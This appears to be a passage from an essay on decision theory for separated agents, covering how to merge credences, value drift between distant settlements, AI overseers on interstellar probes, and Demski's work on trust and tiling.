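In one example, a company's board is split into two equal blocs. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 probability of succeeding and a balloon factory 1/3. The other reverses these figures, and both think the two outcomes are independent. The board bets using the average of the blocs' probabilities. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and returns $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs give this a probability of 5/9, so the board expects to gain about $560 and accepts. A year later, the anvil factory has failed.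 The broker now offers a bet that costs $18,000 and returns $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The blocs' probabilities for the balloon factory still average 1/2, so the board expects to gain $500 and accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a bet on the balloon factory succeeding, and the board would have lost the same amount.

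The board's mistake was to average again after receiving news. If it had averaged the blocs' probabilities for every combination of outcomes at the start, and then updated this merged prior, the anvil factory's failure would have given more weight to the bloc that had expected it. That bloc also thought the balloon factory likely to succeed, so the merged probability of that success would have risen to 5/9. The second bet would then have been worth only about $16,400, and the board would have turned it down.

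Separated sites therefore do better to merge their priors once and update the result. Russell and colleagues discuss rules of this kind, as well as one that uses the geometric mean. For each complete possibility, the geometric rule multiplies the n members' probabilities, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to add up to one. Members get the same answer whether they merge their credences before or after receiving shared evidence. In the board's case, the rule gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, so the board refuses the first bet even though both blocs favour it.

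Russell and colleagues prove that no rule for merging two people's credences can treat them alike, agree with updating, and always preserve a probability on which they agree. A rule for two members that meets the first two conditions must therefore sometimes overrule a unanimous opinion, even though this looks like a fault.

When the members have different evidence, merging their current credences can also lose some of it. Suppose two sites start at even odds on a hypothesis, and each makes an independent observation that favours it by four to one. The geometric rule gives them odds of four to one, but the two observations together support odds of sixteen to one. If the link allows it, the sites should send each other their evidence as well as their credences.

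### Settlements whose values drift

None of these methods works if agents at different sites come to have different goals, because UDT1.1 needs one utility function to rank the joint policies. Different experiences can give copies of one program different goals, and the goals of separate human settlements will almost certainly diverge over thousands of years.

If distant settlements coordinate by consulting copies of each other's decision makers, the copies become less accurate as the originals change. The settlements could prevent this by fixing the values and methods of everyone who makes decisions, or by writing a constitution and never amending it. They could instead exchange new copies at intervals, but only if they stay close enough to keep in touch. So they have to limit either how much they change or how far apart they live. If they all think alike, they may also all make the same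 fatal mistake.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sharing much less. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI overseer, which would enforce a short code and otherwise leave the settlers to govern themselves. The code would protect property rights and forbid destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Enforcement has to be local because a response from another galaxy could take millions of years. The overseers would accept changes to the code from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote, and would receive warnings about newly discovered dangers.

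The proposal replaces a shared utility function with a few shared prohibitions, so differences in values matter less. Revising them is still a problem. If the prohibitions are hard to change, a bad rule might get locked in, but if they are easy to change, hostile settlers have a way around them. News of a change also spreads no faster than light, so distant overseers would enforce different versions until it arrived.

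Forethought points out that identical overseers could all fail from the same bug, while varied designs increase the chance that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If every settlement uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all have the flaw. With 100 independent designs, the chance that all are flawed is practically zero, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 63 per cent. Variety is safer when harm stays within one settlement, but identical overseers are safer when a single failure could destroy everything.

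### Trust between parts of an agent

No one has yet published a full updateless theory for an agent whose computation is spread across separated sites and whose messages take time to travel between them. Nayyar and colleagues' coordinator handles the delays, but it works from a fixed model and has as much computing time as it needs. Policy selection and UDT1.01 deal with limited computing time, but only in a single agent with one line of past selves.

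In *Understanding Trust*, Demski asks when one part of an agent would leave a decision to another part without wanting to overrule it, a question that a fuller theory would have to answer. His results are about "tiling", in which an agent approves of successors that reason as it does. Most earlier work on tiling concerned agents that act on logical proofs. Löb's theorem makes it hard for such an agent to trust the proofs of another that uses the same axioms. Stuart Armstrong observed that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, which suggests that simpler results may be possible. Demski's results cover agents at different decision points, including some that are not stages of a single life. He presents these results as mathematical sketches for others to develop.
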